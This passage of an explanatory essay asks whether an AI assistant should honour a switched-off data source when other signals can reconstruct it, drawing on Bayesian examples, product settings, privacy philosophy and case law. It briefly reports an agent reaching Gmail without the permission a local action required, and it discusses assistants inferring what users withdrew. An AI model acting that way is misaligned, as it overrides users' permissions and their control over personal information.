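# Should an AI assistant honour a switched-off data source when other signals can reconstruct it?

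## Switching off an input that other data can replace

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks for a particular person. It draws on data about that person from sources such as a home camera, a phone's location, an email account or a store of past conversations. Many products let the user switch some of these sources off, but the sources overlap. A calendar and a phone's location often place someone in the same building, and a fact from a deleted conversation may turn up again in a later one. An assistant can therefore sometimes use the remaining sources to work out much of what a switched-off one would have supplied. People disagree about whether it should, because they disagree about whether the user withdrew the use of a device or a piece of information about their life.

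Suppose an assistant runs a household's heating and lights, and the user switches off its camera. The assistant still receives readings from the front-door lock, the electricity meter and the home Wi-Fi because it needs them for other work, such as locking up at night or running the washing machine when power is cheap. Together, these readings give evidence of whether someone is at home, which the camera used to show.

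A *channel* is a source of data about a user. A *withdrawn channel* is one that the user has switched off, denied or deleted, such as the camera here. The *target information* is what that channel would have revealed. *Substitute signals*, here the lock, meter and Wi-Fi readings, are data that the assistant still receives and that bear on the target information. *Reconstruction* is inferring the target information from those signals. An assistant shows *deference* if it refrains from reconstruction, or from keeping, using or sharing the result, because the user withdrew the channel.

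Some products already combine signals like these by design. Google's smart-home app has an opt-in feature called presence sensing. Google's *How smart home devices help presence sensing* lists inputs including an optical sensor that detects whether a door lock's bolt is open or closed, motion sensors in thermostats, and recent volume changes on televisions. The feature also uses phones joining or leaving the home Wi-Fi, according to Google's *Learn about presence sensing & how to manage your data*. Two of Amazon's Echo Show displays can sense presence with ultrasound as well as the camera, and sometimes combine ultrasound with Wi-Fi signals, according to Amazon's *About Camera Settings on Your Echo Show 8 (2025 release)*.

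On Amazon's Echo Show 8, the button that turns off the microphones and camera also stops ultrasonic presence detection, while a separate setting turns off only the detection, according to Amazon's *Turn Presence Detection Off or On with Your Echo Show 8*. The household in the example is a harder case because it has no separate setting for presence detection, and its user has pressed only one switch, labelled "camera".

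### The arithmetic of reconstruction

Bayes' rule determines how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives the odds form, in which the prior odds times the likelihood ratio equals the posterior odds. The prior odds are how many times more probable one possibility is than the other before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the first possibility is true than if the second is. Doctors need the rule to work out the probability of disease from a positive test, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem*.

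Suppose the house is as likely to be occupied as empty on a typical evening, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. The assistant then receives three readings. All the numbers below are invented.

| Reading | How often it appears if someone is at home | How often it appears if the house is empty | Factor in favour of "at home" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock: the door has opened since five o'clock | 60% | 20% | 3 |
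| Meter: power use is above standby level | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Wi-Fi: traffic is heavy | 75% | 15% | 5 |

None of these readings alone would show with much certainty whether someone is at home. The lock reading raises the probability from 50% to 75%, the meter reading would raise it to 80%, and the Wi-Fi reading to about 83%. But if the three are independent, their factors multiply to 3 × 4 × 5 = 60, so the odds become 60 to 1, a probability of 60/61, or 98.4%. Counting evenings gives the same answer. Suppose someone is at home on half of 1,000 evenings. All three readings appear together on 180 of the 500 occupied evenings and on 3 of the 500 empty ones, a ratio of 60 to 1.

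"Independent" needs some care here. The three readings obviously rise and fall together, because people open doors, cook and stream films, and that is exactly why they are evidence about people. The multiplication requires something narrower, namely that once it is settled whether anyone is at home, one reading carries no further information about another. A shared cause other than people breaks this. Say the user has a television on a timer to deter burglars. In an empty house it draws power and streams video at the same moment, so on empty evenings when the meter is high the Wi-Fi is busy 60% of the time, even though across all empty evenings the figure is still 15%. Given the meter reading, heavy Wi-Fi traffic is now only 75/60, or 1.25, times as likely in an occupied house as in an empty one. The odds come to 3 × 4 × 1.25 = 15 to 1, or about 93.8%, and the number of empty evenings that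 look occupied goes from 3 to 12. An assistant that multiplied by 5 regardless would be surer than its evidence allows. (Dependence can also sharpen evidence in some arrangements, but in a home overlap seems the likelier case.)

The result also depends on the prior odds. On a weekday afternoon, when the user is nearly always at work and the prior odds that they are home are 1 to 9, the same three independent readings give odds of 60 to 9, or about 87%. Individual readings can also mislead. Engadget's *Google Home can now use Nest speakers to detect your presence* pointed out, in discussing locks and similar devices, that people sometimes lock the door with somebody still inside.

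Even at 98.4%, the assistant has recovered only part of what the camera supplied. It can infer that someone is probably in, but not who it is or what they are doing. How much more real sensors and models can recover has to be measured, and it varies a good deal with the signals.

### What a present-day assistant receives

Three readings are few by current standards. In 2025 Amazon announced Omnisense, a sensing system that gives Alexa, the assistant on its Echo devices, input from a 13-megapixel camera, audio, ultrasound, Wi-Fi radar, an accelerometer and Wi-Fi CSI (channel state information, which measures how a room and the people in it alter a radio signal). Alexa can also treat a room as empty and turn off the lights after about seven minutes without any signals, according to Amazon's *How Do Alexa Occupancy Routines Work?*.

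Connected accounts often reveal more than sensors do. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) for Google's assistant lists, among other data, emails, files, events and photos from connected apps, call and message logs, contacts, and the names of smart-home devices. If the user in the example has a flight at six in her calendar, that entry may reveal more about whether she is at home than the meter and the lock together.

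ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey assistants that carry information from one session to the next. They argue that this information includes more than "memory" suggests, such as lists of unfinished tasks, permissions, login credentials and records of earlier actions, any of which can shape what the assistant does next.

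Users supply the last group, metadata, mostly without noticing. According to its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI collects the IP address, time zone, device type and time of each request, and works out the user's general area from the IP address. Users can disguise their IP address but cannot switch it off, because every request sent over the internet needs one. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) also counts typing behaviour as metadata. When the paper's sample writing assistant polished an email to a manager about a raise, it recorded not only the draft but also that the user had deleted a sentence about treatment costs and paused for 42 seconds on the salary line.

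### What "off" can stop

"Off" can refer to several settings that stop different things. Kochar and colleagues audited the documented controls of 30 AI products in October 2026 and found that companies provide these settings unevenly.

A user can deny a permission, so that the software refuses the assistant access to a sensor or an account. The camera in the household is off in this sense. Kochar and colleagues found some way to limit device sensors and permissions in 15 of the 29 products to which the question applied. Permissions can fail for reasons unrelated to inference. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents and found that ChatGPT's agent mode, which works through a remote browser, got into Gmail without the permission that the same action required locally. An agent that does this still accesses the account itself, while reconstruction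 starts from other data that the assistant may have every right to hold.

A user can also pause collection, which stops new entries in a record and leaves the old ones in place. Gemini's "Keep activity" setting works roughly like this. When it is off, future chats do not appear in the user's activity history, and Google does not train its models on them unless the user sends feedback. Google still stores these chats for 72 hours, and Gemini uses the last 24 hours of a chat as context for its replies.

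Turning personalisation off stops the assistant from using the data to tailor its answers, but does not delete the data. Of the 28 products in the audit, 18 let users turn off or limit memory, and 11 let them turn off personalisation from other data. OpenAI warns that switching off Memory does not delete past chats, and that ChatGPT may form new memories from those chats if the user later switches Memory back on.

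Deleting a record is the most widely available control, and 27 of the 30 products offer it. However, deletion may not remove what was already derived from the record. Deleting a chat in ChatGPT does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and disconnecting an app blocks future access without removing conversations that already used its content. According to Ding and colleagues, this is a general weakness of current agents, because nothing in their design prevents a deleted record from surviving in data derived from it, such as a summary.

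Finally, a user can ask the assistant to forget one fact, for example that she has separated from her husband. This request applies to a piece of information, whereas switching off a camera or deleting a chat applies to a source. That makes it clearer what the user wants forgotten, but not what the request will do. ChatGPT's option "Don't mention this again" makes it mention the fact less often but leaves the original chat, file or email in place. To remove the fact, the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where she first shared it, and every other source where it appears.

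### Five things an assistant does with information

These settings differ so much because an assistant can do at least five separate things with information, and stopping one of them need not stop the next. In the household they look like this:

- *Collecting* is receiving the lock, meter and Wi-Fi readings.
- *Inferring* is concluding from them that someone is probably at home.
- *Keeping* is storing that conclusion, or the pattern it forms over several weeks ("usually in by six").
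- *Using* is acting on it, for instance by turning the heating down in an empty house.
- *Telling* is passing it on, whether to the user, a flatmate or a delivery firm.

Kochar and colleagues likewise treat collection, inference, retention and sharing as preferences that a user could set separately, but one of their prototypes blurs inference and retention. A user ran eight ordinary web searches, including metformin side effects, food benefits and signs of anxiety. A classifier drew conclusions about the user from each query, and with no privacy preference set, these formed a profile covering health, money, housing, mental health and employment. When the user opted out of inference, the search results stayed the same and the software kept the conclusions out of the profile, but the inferences were "still computed but not kept". The setting was named for inference but actually controlled retention.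 This may be enough for someone worried about a permanent file, but not for someone who objects to the software working out that they are anxious in the first place.

In the part of its privacy policy for residents of particular US states, OpenAI promises not to process sensitive data to infer characteristics about the user. This restricts inference, but collection continues. "Don't mention this again" mainly restricts what the assistant says, and an assistant can use information without mentioning it. Ding and colleagues note that a stored preference can silently fix the default settings of a tool the assistant operates. Similarly, the household assistant could lower the heating every time it judged the house empty without ever saying or writing anything about who was in.

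An assistant can therefore honour a switched-off source to different degrees. It might compute occupancy for the heating and discard the result within the minute, keep a record for the user's own later questions but refuse to share it with anyone else, or never combine the three readings.

### Three positions

On the *channel view*, the switch only stops collection through the camera, so the assistant may draw any conclusion that the lock, meter and Wi-Fi data support. On the *information view*, the switch covers the target information from any source, so the assistant should not work out whether anyone is at home. On the *context view*, whether reconstruction is acceptable depends on the setting's norms and purpose, so the same inference might be fine for running the heating and wrong for choosing advertisements.

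All three views rule out turning the camera back on, but they disagree about inferring what it would have shown and about whatever follows from that inference. An assistant whose makers never considered the question will behave as the channel view allows, because it has the readings and nothing stops it from combining them.

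## The view that the switch governs only the channel

Software follows the channel view by default, but the view also has a reasoned defence, which starts with rights. The household's user gave the assistant access to the lock, meter and Wi-Fi readings. On this defence, she therefore has no privacy complaint when it draws a conclusion from them, even one it used to get from the camera.

### The Inference Principle

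The philosopher Jakob Mainz defends a general form of this claim in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (2022). Under his Inference Principle, anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. For example, an observer who legitimately holds two pieces of information, α and β, may infer a third, γ, from them, even if the person γ concerns wants to hide it and had no idea that α revealed it.

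In one of Mainz's examples, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom knows from a textbook that people on dialysis have dysfunctional kidneys, so he concludes that Smith does. Smith was unaware of the connection and would rather Tom didn't know about his kidneys. Mainz finds no violation of Smith's privacy, because Tom learned about the dialysis from Smith and inferred the kidney problem using a fact from a textbook.

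In another example, Jones often tells his neighbour Tim, a data scientist, technical details about his pickup truck. Tim trains a machine-learning model on public databases and finds that owners of that type of truck are very likely to vote Republican. Jones keeps his politics to himself, but Tim has his computer calculate the probability that Jones votes Republican. Mainz again finds no violation. This example is closer to the household's case because, as with the three readings, a computer does the inferring and the conclusion is only probable.

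Mainz's main argument is that whatever arises from an unobjectionable situation by unobjectionable steps is itself unobjectionable. He compares this to Robert Nozick's theory of justice, in which a distribution of goods, however unequal, is just if it arose from a just one by just steps. On Mainz's view, how the observer reached γ matters, but the person's wish to keep γ hidden doesn't. As it stands, though, the argument assumes part of what it needs to prove, because inference is one of the steps, and people who think inference can violate privacy object to that step.

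Mainz therefore needs separate grounds for treating inference as harmless. He points out that if Tom violated Smith's right, merely having a thought can violate someone's rights, which many philosophers deny. He also considers what a duty not to infer would require. Suppose Tim already knew the statistics when Jones moved in, and knew that he couldn't stop himself from drawing the conclusion. Under such a duty, Tim would have some obligation to look away when Jones drove home and to cover his ears when Jones started talking about the truck, even though Jones is keen to tell him.

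These grounds are weaker for an assistant. Software that compares three readings isn't having a thought of the kind people want to protect, and a developer can often leave the comparison out of the program, though preventing the conclusion may be harder once a language model has all three readings. Mainz says his case doesn't rest on the point about thoughts, since Tim's computer does the inferring and it would still seem strange to accuse Tim of violating a right. His case then rests on a fairly strong intuition about one neighbour and one truck, but that example doesn't involve a device that someone installed in her own home.

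The principle does not cover inferences from information that someone obtained illegitimately, and deception can make obtaining it illegitimate. Mainz suggests that the principle might not apply if Tom had asked about the dialysis because he knew what the answer would reveal and Smith did not. A company would face the same problem if it persuaded the user to connect her electricity meter "for cheaper washing" when it really wanted a replacement for the camera. Even when the principle applies, people can misuse a conclusion that they were entitled to draw, as in Mainz's example of political advertising that manipulates voters.

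Mainz also grants that an inference can reduce someone's privacy without violating their right to it. So even if the principle is true, it doesn't settle what an assistant should do. Tim owes Jones little beyond respect for his rights, but people expect an assistant to act on their behalf, and it could let them down without violating any right.

### Thomson's account of privacy

The older source of this position is the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1975 paper *The Right to Privacy*. It opens with police who use an X-ray device to watch Smith through the walls of his house and an amplifier to listen to him. They protest that they let him alone, since they never went near him. Thomson concludes that privacy can't simply be a right "to be let alone".

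Thomson proposes that privacy is not a separate right. According to *Thomson on privacy*, a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, she builds it from parts of other rights, chiefly property rights and rights over one's own person. For example, the owner of a watch has a claim that others not look at it without permission. According to the notes, she thinks that wearing the watch in public gives that permission, while keeping it at home does not.

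Thomson thinks people have rights against certain ways of finding out facts, such as torture, threats or X-raying a house, and against certain uses of facts, such as repeating what one promised to keep secret. But she thinks nobody has a right that a fact simply stay unknown. In a passage that Mainz quotes, she denies that anyone violates a man's right to privacy "by simply knowing something about him". She also thinks that acquaintances who gossip about you violate none of your rights if they learned everything innocently and break no confidence.

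In the household, this explains why turning the camera back on would be wrong while reading the meter is not. It also suggests a limit that defenders of the channel view should accept. While an assistant that looks at the volume of Wi-Fi traffic is interpreting data it already receives, one that starts measuring how bodies disturb the router's radio signal is taking a new step to find people behind walls, much like the police with their X-ray device. If it starts doing so after the user switches the camera off, it has opened a new channel and should need separate permission.

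### One control for each source

The practical case for the channel view is that the user pressed a switch marked "camera", not "presence", and she can check that the camera has stopped. If the switch also covered everything a camera might show, its limits would be hard to define, because a camera shows not only whether someone is at home but also what they eat and how late they go to bed.

Munch and Mainz, in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, discuss a requirement that supports a clear rule of this kind. Rights create duties for other people, who must in principle be able to find out the facts that determine those duties. Otherwise they will either wrong someone unknowingly or give up something harmless out of caution. Munch and Mainz apply this to people who share information about themselves that also reveals something about others. It bears on assistants too, because an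 assistant can check whether the camera is off, but only the user knows what she hoped to hide.

This argument has limits, because an assistant can ask the user what she meant. Munch and Mainz also make an exception for common knowledge, such as that identical twins share their genes. Everyone also knows that an indoor camera shows whether anyone is in.

Google's documentation describes controls arranged by source. Google's help page on search says that the company estimates a user's current location from several sources, most of which have a control of their own:

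| Source of location | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| The device's own positioning | Allow or deny it for the whole device, an app or a website |
| Saved home or work address | Edit or delete it in the Google Account |
| Past activity on Google services | Delete saved activity or turn off the setting that saves it |
| IP address | Nothing in Google's settings |

At the bottom of the search results, Google shows which source it relied on, for example "From your device" or "From your internet address". Whatever the settings, Google "will always estimate the general area" a user is searching from, which covers more than 3 square kilometres and has at least 1,000 users.

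Switching off one source leaves the others working. Google's Timeline, for instance, is an optional record of the places a user has been. According to Google's policy page on location, turning it off does not affect location data that other settings save or that Google's products derive from an IP address. Similarly, when Android's Location Accuracy setting is off, the phone stops using Wi-Fi and mobile networks to find its position but still uses GPS and its own sensors, such as the accelerometer and barometer, according to Google's *How Location Accuracy improves location*.

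A general area of 3 square kilometres is a poor substitute for a precise location, so most of these signals fall well short of reconstructing one. Saved addresses come closer. If a user has saved her home address and Google estimates that she is at home, it uses the exact address for her search. Google describes this separately from the device permission, which suggests that a user could deny Google access to her phone's location and still get results based on her exact address.

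According to Google's privacy pages for Gemini, the assistant may receive a precise location from another Google service, such as Maps, to fulfil a request, even when the precise location setting in the Google app is off. Gemini then gets the kind of data the user withheld without having to infer it. Google can argue that the permission applies to only one app and that Maps has its own.

Similarly, suppose a separate security app in the household still uses the camera and sends "person detected" alerts to the user's phone, where the assistant reads her notifications. The assistant is using a withdrawn channel if the channel is the camera, but not if it is only the assistant's direct connection to the camera. The user pressed a switch marked "camera", so the first reading seems more natural. A defender of the channel view has to settle this in advance, because the view's main attraction is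 that everyone can tell what the switch does.

Google's practice shows that a company can run source-by-source controls on a very large scale and explain them publicly. Users who read these pages get fair warning, but probably few people read them before using a switch.

### The three readings at home

People constantly infer who is at home. A flatmate who hears the front door and sees a light under it concludes that someone is in, and covering a camera in the hall doesn't oblige her to stop drawing such conclusions. An assistant that runs a house has even less choice about interpreting what it receives. It needs some idea of whether anyone is still out before it locks up at night, and it has to follow how much electricity the house uses and when in order to run the washing machine when power is cheap.

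These judgements already carry information about whether anyone is at home. In the earlier example, the lock reading alone made it 75% likely, and all three readings together made it 98.4% likely. A rule against working out whether someone is in would have to limit how confident the assistant may become, or else forbid it from interpreting its own lock's readings. The channel view needs no such threshold, which is probably the best practical argument for it.

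The household example also shows a gap in the view. To reach 98.4%, the assistant needs to know how often each meter reading appears when someone is at home, and it may have learned this by comparing the meter with the camera for months before the user switched the camera off. In that case, in Mainz's terms, α is tonight's meter reading and β is a regularity the assistant learned using the camera.

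The Inference Principle seems to allow the assistant to keep using β, since it obtained the footage legitimately. But Mainz notes that when people withdraw their consent from a company such as Google, we normally think it should make no further inferences, even though its past ones violated no right. A switch labelled "camera" doesn't make clear whether turning it off withdraws consent to any further use of the footage or only pauses collection. If it withdraws consent, the assistant should discard what it learned from the footage and rely on general figures from elsewhere. If it only pauses collection, the assistant may keep its figures.

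### What the user gave the data for

Critics can also challenge the word "legitimately". The user connected the lock so that the assistant could lock up at night. If that purpose was a condition of her sharing the readings, the assistant doesn't legitimately hold them for working out when she is in. The Inference Principle can't rule out this objection, because Mainz deliberately takes no position on what makes possession of information legitimate. Thomson's account also allows it, since people can share information on agreed conditions.

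A defender can reply that a condition binds only if both sides know about it. The user set no condition, and she wanted help running her home, which includes not heating it when it is empty. This reply works well for heating but badly if the company infers occupancy to help an insurer set her premium. The defender can say that the use is wrong in that case, not the inference, but companies usually make inferences in order to use them, so the distinction gives the user little protection.

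Mainz argues more broadly that a person who waives her right over some information also waives it over whatever follows from that information. He is responding to philosophers who hold that an inference can violate privacy if the person never meant to reveal its result. He points out that, on some accounts, consent depends on what a person communicates, even if she intended something else. But the user also communicates something when she switches the camera off, and it may be more than what is written on the label.

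In their later paper, Munch and Mainz reject the broad waiver. They give the example of a man who sends a friend a holiday photograph from the beach. The friend might infer from the man's skin that he has early skin cancer, or from his missing wedding ring that he and his partner had a serious conflict. The man can't foresee what a particular friend will be able to infer, so Munch and Mainz think it unfair to treat him as having permitted the inference. In their view, he has only permitted his friend to see what the picture contains.

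Munch and Mainz don't argue that people have a right against inferences, so the Inference Principle could still be true. But its defenders now have to show that the user never had such a right, because they can no longer say that she gave it up when she connected the lock.

### What a machine can infer

The examples of Tom and the flatmate also make machine inference look more modest than it is. A flatmate who notices a light has probably forgotten it by the next morning, while an assistant can check three readings every minute for years and store the results. Munch and Mainz acknowledge that statistical systems find patterns people can't see, and that this is a different worry from other people making simple deductions in their heads.

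The possible harm also differs. *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that inference can harm someone who has disclosed nothing new. It contrasts a phone number buried in an old record with a constantly updated profile, which makes a person "legible to strangers with minimal effort". A record of when the user is usually at home would be useful to a burglar or a violent former partner.

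Mainz replies to the worry about scale by discussing Facebook, which could infer the politics of someone who has no account from what her friends share. In the household case, the lock and meter similarly reveal information about a flatmate who never agreed to anything. Mainz argues that neither the number of people involved nor the greater accuracy makes a difference in principle, because everyone makes similar guesses about their acquaintances. He thinks that if Facebook acts wrongly, it does so in how it uses the inferences or in how it collected the data.

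This is convincing for a single evening, because it is hard to see whom the assistant wrongs by calculating odds of 60 to 1 and turning the heating up. It is less convincing for a pattern stored over several months. People may tolerate each other's guesses partly because the guesses are occasional and soon forgotten. If so, that tolerance doesn't automatically extend to a system that guesses routinely and stores the results. Munch and Mainz themselves accept that those who routinely exploit such inferences may sometimes have a duty not to.

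A defender of the channel view could let the assistant infer freely but limit what it stores and discloses. The assistant would work out whether anyone is home, set the heating and delete the result. That would address much of the worry about scale, but the protection would come from a separate rule about retention, because on the channel view the camera switch doesn't restrict which conclusions an assistant stores.

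## The view that the switch withdraws the information

Suppose the user switches off the camera and the assistant is still 98.4% sure, from other signals, that she is at home. On the information view, it has disregarded her choice, because she withdrew the information about whether anyone is in, and the camera was only the means of getting it.

### A refusal with a way round it

The simplest argument for this view is that if a user switches off a source and the assistant infers the same fact from other signals, the switch has given her no control over whether the assistant obtains that fact.

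In *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, the philosophers Rumbold and Wilson (2018) describe a program called Creepy that worked around Twitter's optional location setting. Photographs that people shared through linked services often recorded where they had been taken, usually without the user's knowledge. Creepy downloaded the photographs, extracted the locations and plotted them on a map, where clusters revealed the user's home and workplace. Rumbold and Wilson think that anyone who used Creepy to map a person's movements would wrong that person. They draw on the philosopher Andrei Marmor's idea that privacy protects a reasonable measure of control over how people present themselves to others. On this view, other people have a duty not to circumvent someone's efforts to exercise that control. Companies have used similar workarounds, and in 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against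 one of these companies, the advertising firm InMobi.

The philosopher Lauritz Munch goes further and, according to Mainz, sees no good reason to treat looking through a wall with an X-ray device as a worse threat to privacy than learning the same thing by statistical inference. Mainz replies that people object to the X-ray but accept the inference because whoever draws the inference obtained the underlying data legitimately.

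Munch's comparison requires the two methods to yield the same information, but in the household the three readings recover only part of what the camera showed. The circumvention argument is therefore stronger the more the readings can reconstruct. It also assumes that the user meant to withhold the information itself. If she switched off the camera because she didn't want it to film her undressed, heating that responds to an occupied house doesn't circumvent her decision. The assistant is working around her refusal if it starts combining the readings because the camera is off, but not if it has always combined them for the heating.

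### Inferring what someone kept back

Mainz's Inference Principle permits any inference from legitimately held information. If it is right, even a user who has lost control may have no complaint. Rumbold and Wilson reject the principle because of their view of what giving up a right requires.

Rumbold and Wilson disagree with Thomson, who thinks the owner of a picture waives her right over it if she invites someone to look. Thomson thinks she also waives it, unintentionally, if she carelessly leaves the picture where a visitor would have trouble avoiding it. Rumbold and Wilson say that nobody can waive a right by accident. A driver who leaves the keys in her car, for example, hasn't given the car away. On their account, someone who publishes information keeps her right over anything she didn't realise it revealed and wouldn't otherwise have released.

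Rumbold and Wilson illustrate this with Annabel, a famous actress who posts her DNA online to support medical research. She doesn't know that it shows she has a rare genetic disorder. Brian, a researcher, works this out and tells the newspapers. They think he violates her right to privacy, although she published the DNA on purpose.

Their real-world example is Samaritans Radar. In 2014 the Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in Britain and Ireland, launched a web app that scanned the public tweets of the people a user followed. When a tweet suggested distress, the app alerted the user without telling the person who had written it. The charity said that privacy wasn't an issue because the tweets were public. Within days people were petitioning against the app, and the charity withdrew it permanently nine days after the launch. The anger counts against treating the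 Inference Principle as common sense, though it doesn't prove that Radar violated anyone's rights.

The account has an awkward consequence, which Rumbold and Wilson accept. Suppose Annabel meets Sherlock Holmes at a party and he deduces her disorder from her stories. He infringes her right if he makes any effort to deduce it, even if he never tells anyone. Three qualifications make this less extreme:

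- Some inferences are unavoidable. If a friend claims to have spent the summer training as a chef, one mouthful of his cooking may settle the matter. A duty that nobody can fulfil lapses, but related duties survive. Someone who can't help hearing the neighbours argue should still avoid listening closely or repeating what they said.
- Infringing a right can be justified. It may be acceptable to tell the family that your sister has lost her job if they can then support her.
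- The duty covers only what the observer has reason to think the person wanted to keep private. Brian may publish Annabel's eye colour.

Mainz thinks the first qualification fits badly with the rest. If privacy is important enough to restrict what people conclude in their own heads, they should have to make considerable efforts before the duty lapses. He points out that we normally excuse people from a demanding duty, such as giving to distant strangers, only after they have done a great deal. This is a fair objection to a rule for neighbours, but it has less force for an assistant, because its developer can make much of the effort once, in the design.

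The third qualification is the most useful for the household. An ordinary observer has to guess what people want to hide, whereas the assistant knows that the user switched something off, which is ambiguous evidence of her wishes. Rumbold and Wilson suggest looking for clues in what else the person does. If she switched off the motion sensors in the same week, the assistant has good reason to think she doesn't want it to know when she is in. If she left on a heating mode called "warm the house when I'm home", she probably doesn't mind.

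### Heat from the wall of a house

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the justices of the U.S. Supreme Court argued about whether an inference can intrude on a home. Federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana under high-intensity lamps in his Oregon home. In January 1992, they scanned the house from a car with a thermal imager, which turns infrared radiation into a picture of relative warmth. The garage roof and a side wall were hotter than the rest of the house, and the house was much warmer than its neighbours. A judge issued a warrant based on the scan, informants' tips and utility bills, and the agents found more than 100 plants.

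The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and the Court held by five votes to four that the scan was a search. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the police conduct a search when they use sense-enhancing technology to learn anything about the inside of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by entering it, at least if the technology is not in general public use. The government objected that the imager had detected only heat on the outside of the house. Scalia answered that a powerful microphone also picks up only the sound that leaves a house. He refused to exempt trivial details, since an imager might reveal when "the lady of the house takes her daily sauna and bath".

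Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, distinguished surveillance "through the wall" from observation "off the wall". The agents had measured the outside of the building and drawn a conclusion about the inside, and he thought it absurd to call their reasoning a search. Any passer-by might notice snow melting faster on a warm roof. Under the majority's rule, Stevens said, an officer would have searched a home if he saw a man carry a pizza into it at night through an infrared camera and concluded that somebody inside likes pizza.

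Scalia replied that if the need for inference made surveillance lawful, the police could use radar to look through walls, because someone has to interpret its output too. In an earlier case, the Court had found an unlawful search when the police inferred from a radio beeper that a can of ether was inside a house. Scalia objected to the agents taking the measurement, and in a footnote he wrote that if Stevens meant only that an inference is not itself a search, "we certainly agree".

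*Kyllo* therefore supports the information view less than its outcome suggests. Both sides accepted that reasoning from information already in hand is not a search, and the household assistant already has its readings. Its electricity data also resembles Kyllo's utility bills more than the thermal image, and the Court left open whether the bills and the other evidence could support the warrant without the scan. Scalia observed that the police might learn how many people are in a house by watching it all year, but that this wouldn't entitle them to break in and count. He treated the same fact as available by one method and off limits by another, which is close to the channel view.

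Scalia's reason for the rule in Kyllo can still support the information view. He didn't want people's privacy at home to depend on which signals leak out and how well technology can read them. His exception for technology in general use is hard to reconcile with that reason. Stevens thought the exception perverse because the threat to privacy is likely to grow as intrusive equipment spreads, and door sensors and smart meters are now common.

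The U.S. Supreme Court has since extended protection to location records, holding in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that the police conducted a search when they acquired a suspect's location data from Google. That holding is also about obtaining data. Both cases are only analogies, because the Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not a company's assistant.

### A right to reasonable inferences

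In Europe, data protection law does restrict companies. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt examine how well it handles the inferences companies draw about people. They call these inferences "economy class" personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, because people have weaker rights over them than over the data they supplied.

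Notice rules require a company to tell people about data it collects from them or obtains from someone else, but they don't cover conclusions the company draws itself. The company would tell the household's user about the lock data but might never tell her about the occupancy estimate. She could ask to see the estimate under her right of access, although the company may be able to limit its answer by citing trade secrets.

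Correcting an inference is harder still, because the European Court of Justice has largely limited data protection law to checking what goes into a decision. In a 2014 case about residence permits, it treated facts such as an applicant's name as personal data, but not the legal analysis of the application. In 2017 it accepted that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data, but he could dispute the marking only through the examination's own appeals procedure, not through data protection law. Wachter and Mittelstadt point out that people assessed by private companies often have no such procedure. The GDPR lets people contest some fully automated decisions, but a challenge is unlikely to succeed unless the decision broke some other rule.

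The law is stricter about sensitive data, such as data revealing someone's health, religion or sexual orientation. Legal scholars disagree about when ordinary data counts as sensitive because of what it implies. One argues that a pizzeria delivering to a drug treatment centre holds sensitive data only if it intends to infer something about its customers' health. Wachter and Mittelstadt reject intention as the test, because a postcode can stand in for ethnicity and affect a decision without anyone intending it.

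The Court of Justice read the category broadly in 2022, after their article. The case concerned Lithuanian declarations of interest published online, which included information about people's spouses or partners, according to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*. According to *The CJEU*, by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the court treated information that might imply someone's sexual orientation as sensitive. *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, warns that deleting the sensitive fields from a database may not be enough if proxies remain. The ruling helps the household's user only indirectly, because being at home is not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, though a house that uses almost no power every Saturday might reveal its occupant's religion.

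Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right that would apply to "high-risk" inferences. An inference would qualify if it invades privacy or damages someone's reputation, or is likely to. It would also qualify if it is hard to verify and feeds into an important decision, such as whether to grant a loan. Before drawing such inferences at scale, a company would have to explain:

1. why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference;
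2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision in question;
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge an inference they thought unreasonable. If it concerned a checkable fact, such as whether someone owns a home, the company would be expected to correct any error. If it was a prediction, the person could add information and argue against it, but the company could keep its view. A former German law on credit scoring is a partial precedent. It required sound methods and relevant data, and prohibited scores based only on an address.

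In the household, the switch matters most under the first test, because the company would have to say why meter readings are an acceptable basis for a conclusion that the user has just stopped the camera from supplying. It couldn't simply reply that everyone expects assistants to do this, because Wachter and Mittelstadt deny that a practice becomes justified by becoming normal. Under the second test, the company could defend using the conclusion to control the heating more easily than using it to set an insurance premium. An assistant would fail the third test if it overlooked that the television was on a timer and so was surer than its evidence allowed.

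This is weaker than the information view, since a company with a good enough answer could go ahead. But it still means that permission to hold data does not extend to every conclusion drawn from it.

### Everything that follows from permitted data

If the switch covers information from every source, it matters how much an assistant would have to ignore. Accorsi and Müller's 2013 workshop paper, *Preventive Inference Control in Data-centric Business Models*, gives a definition that helps to work this out.

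They start with the *core*, *K*, which is the set of data items that a user's privacy settings permit a company to have. An inference rule, written *A → d*, means that anyone with the items in set *A* can derive item *d*. For example, a full address may be enough to find someone's telephone number. The *extent*, *E*, contains every item outside the core that the rules make derivable, including items that take several steps. The *inferential closure*, *C*, is the two together:

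*C = K ∪ E*

Even if a user hides her telephone number and the software enforces that setting perfectly, it may still be possible to work out the number from her address.

In the household, the core contains the position of the lock's bolt, the power use and the Wi-Fi traffic. The extent contains whatever follows from these, such as whether the door is locked, whether someone is home and, after a few weeks, her usual bedtime.

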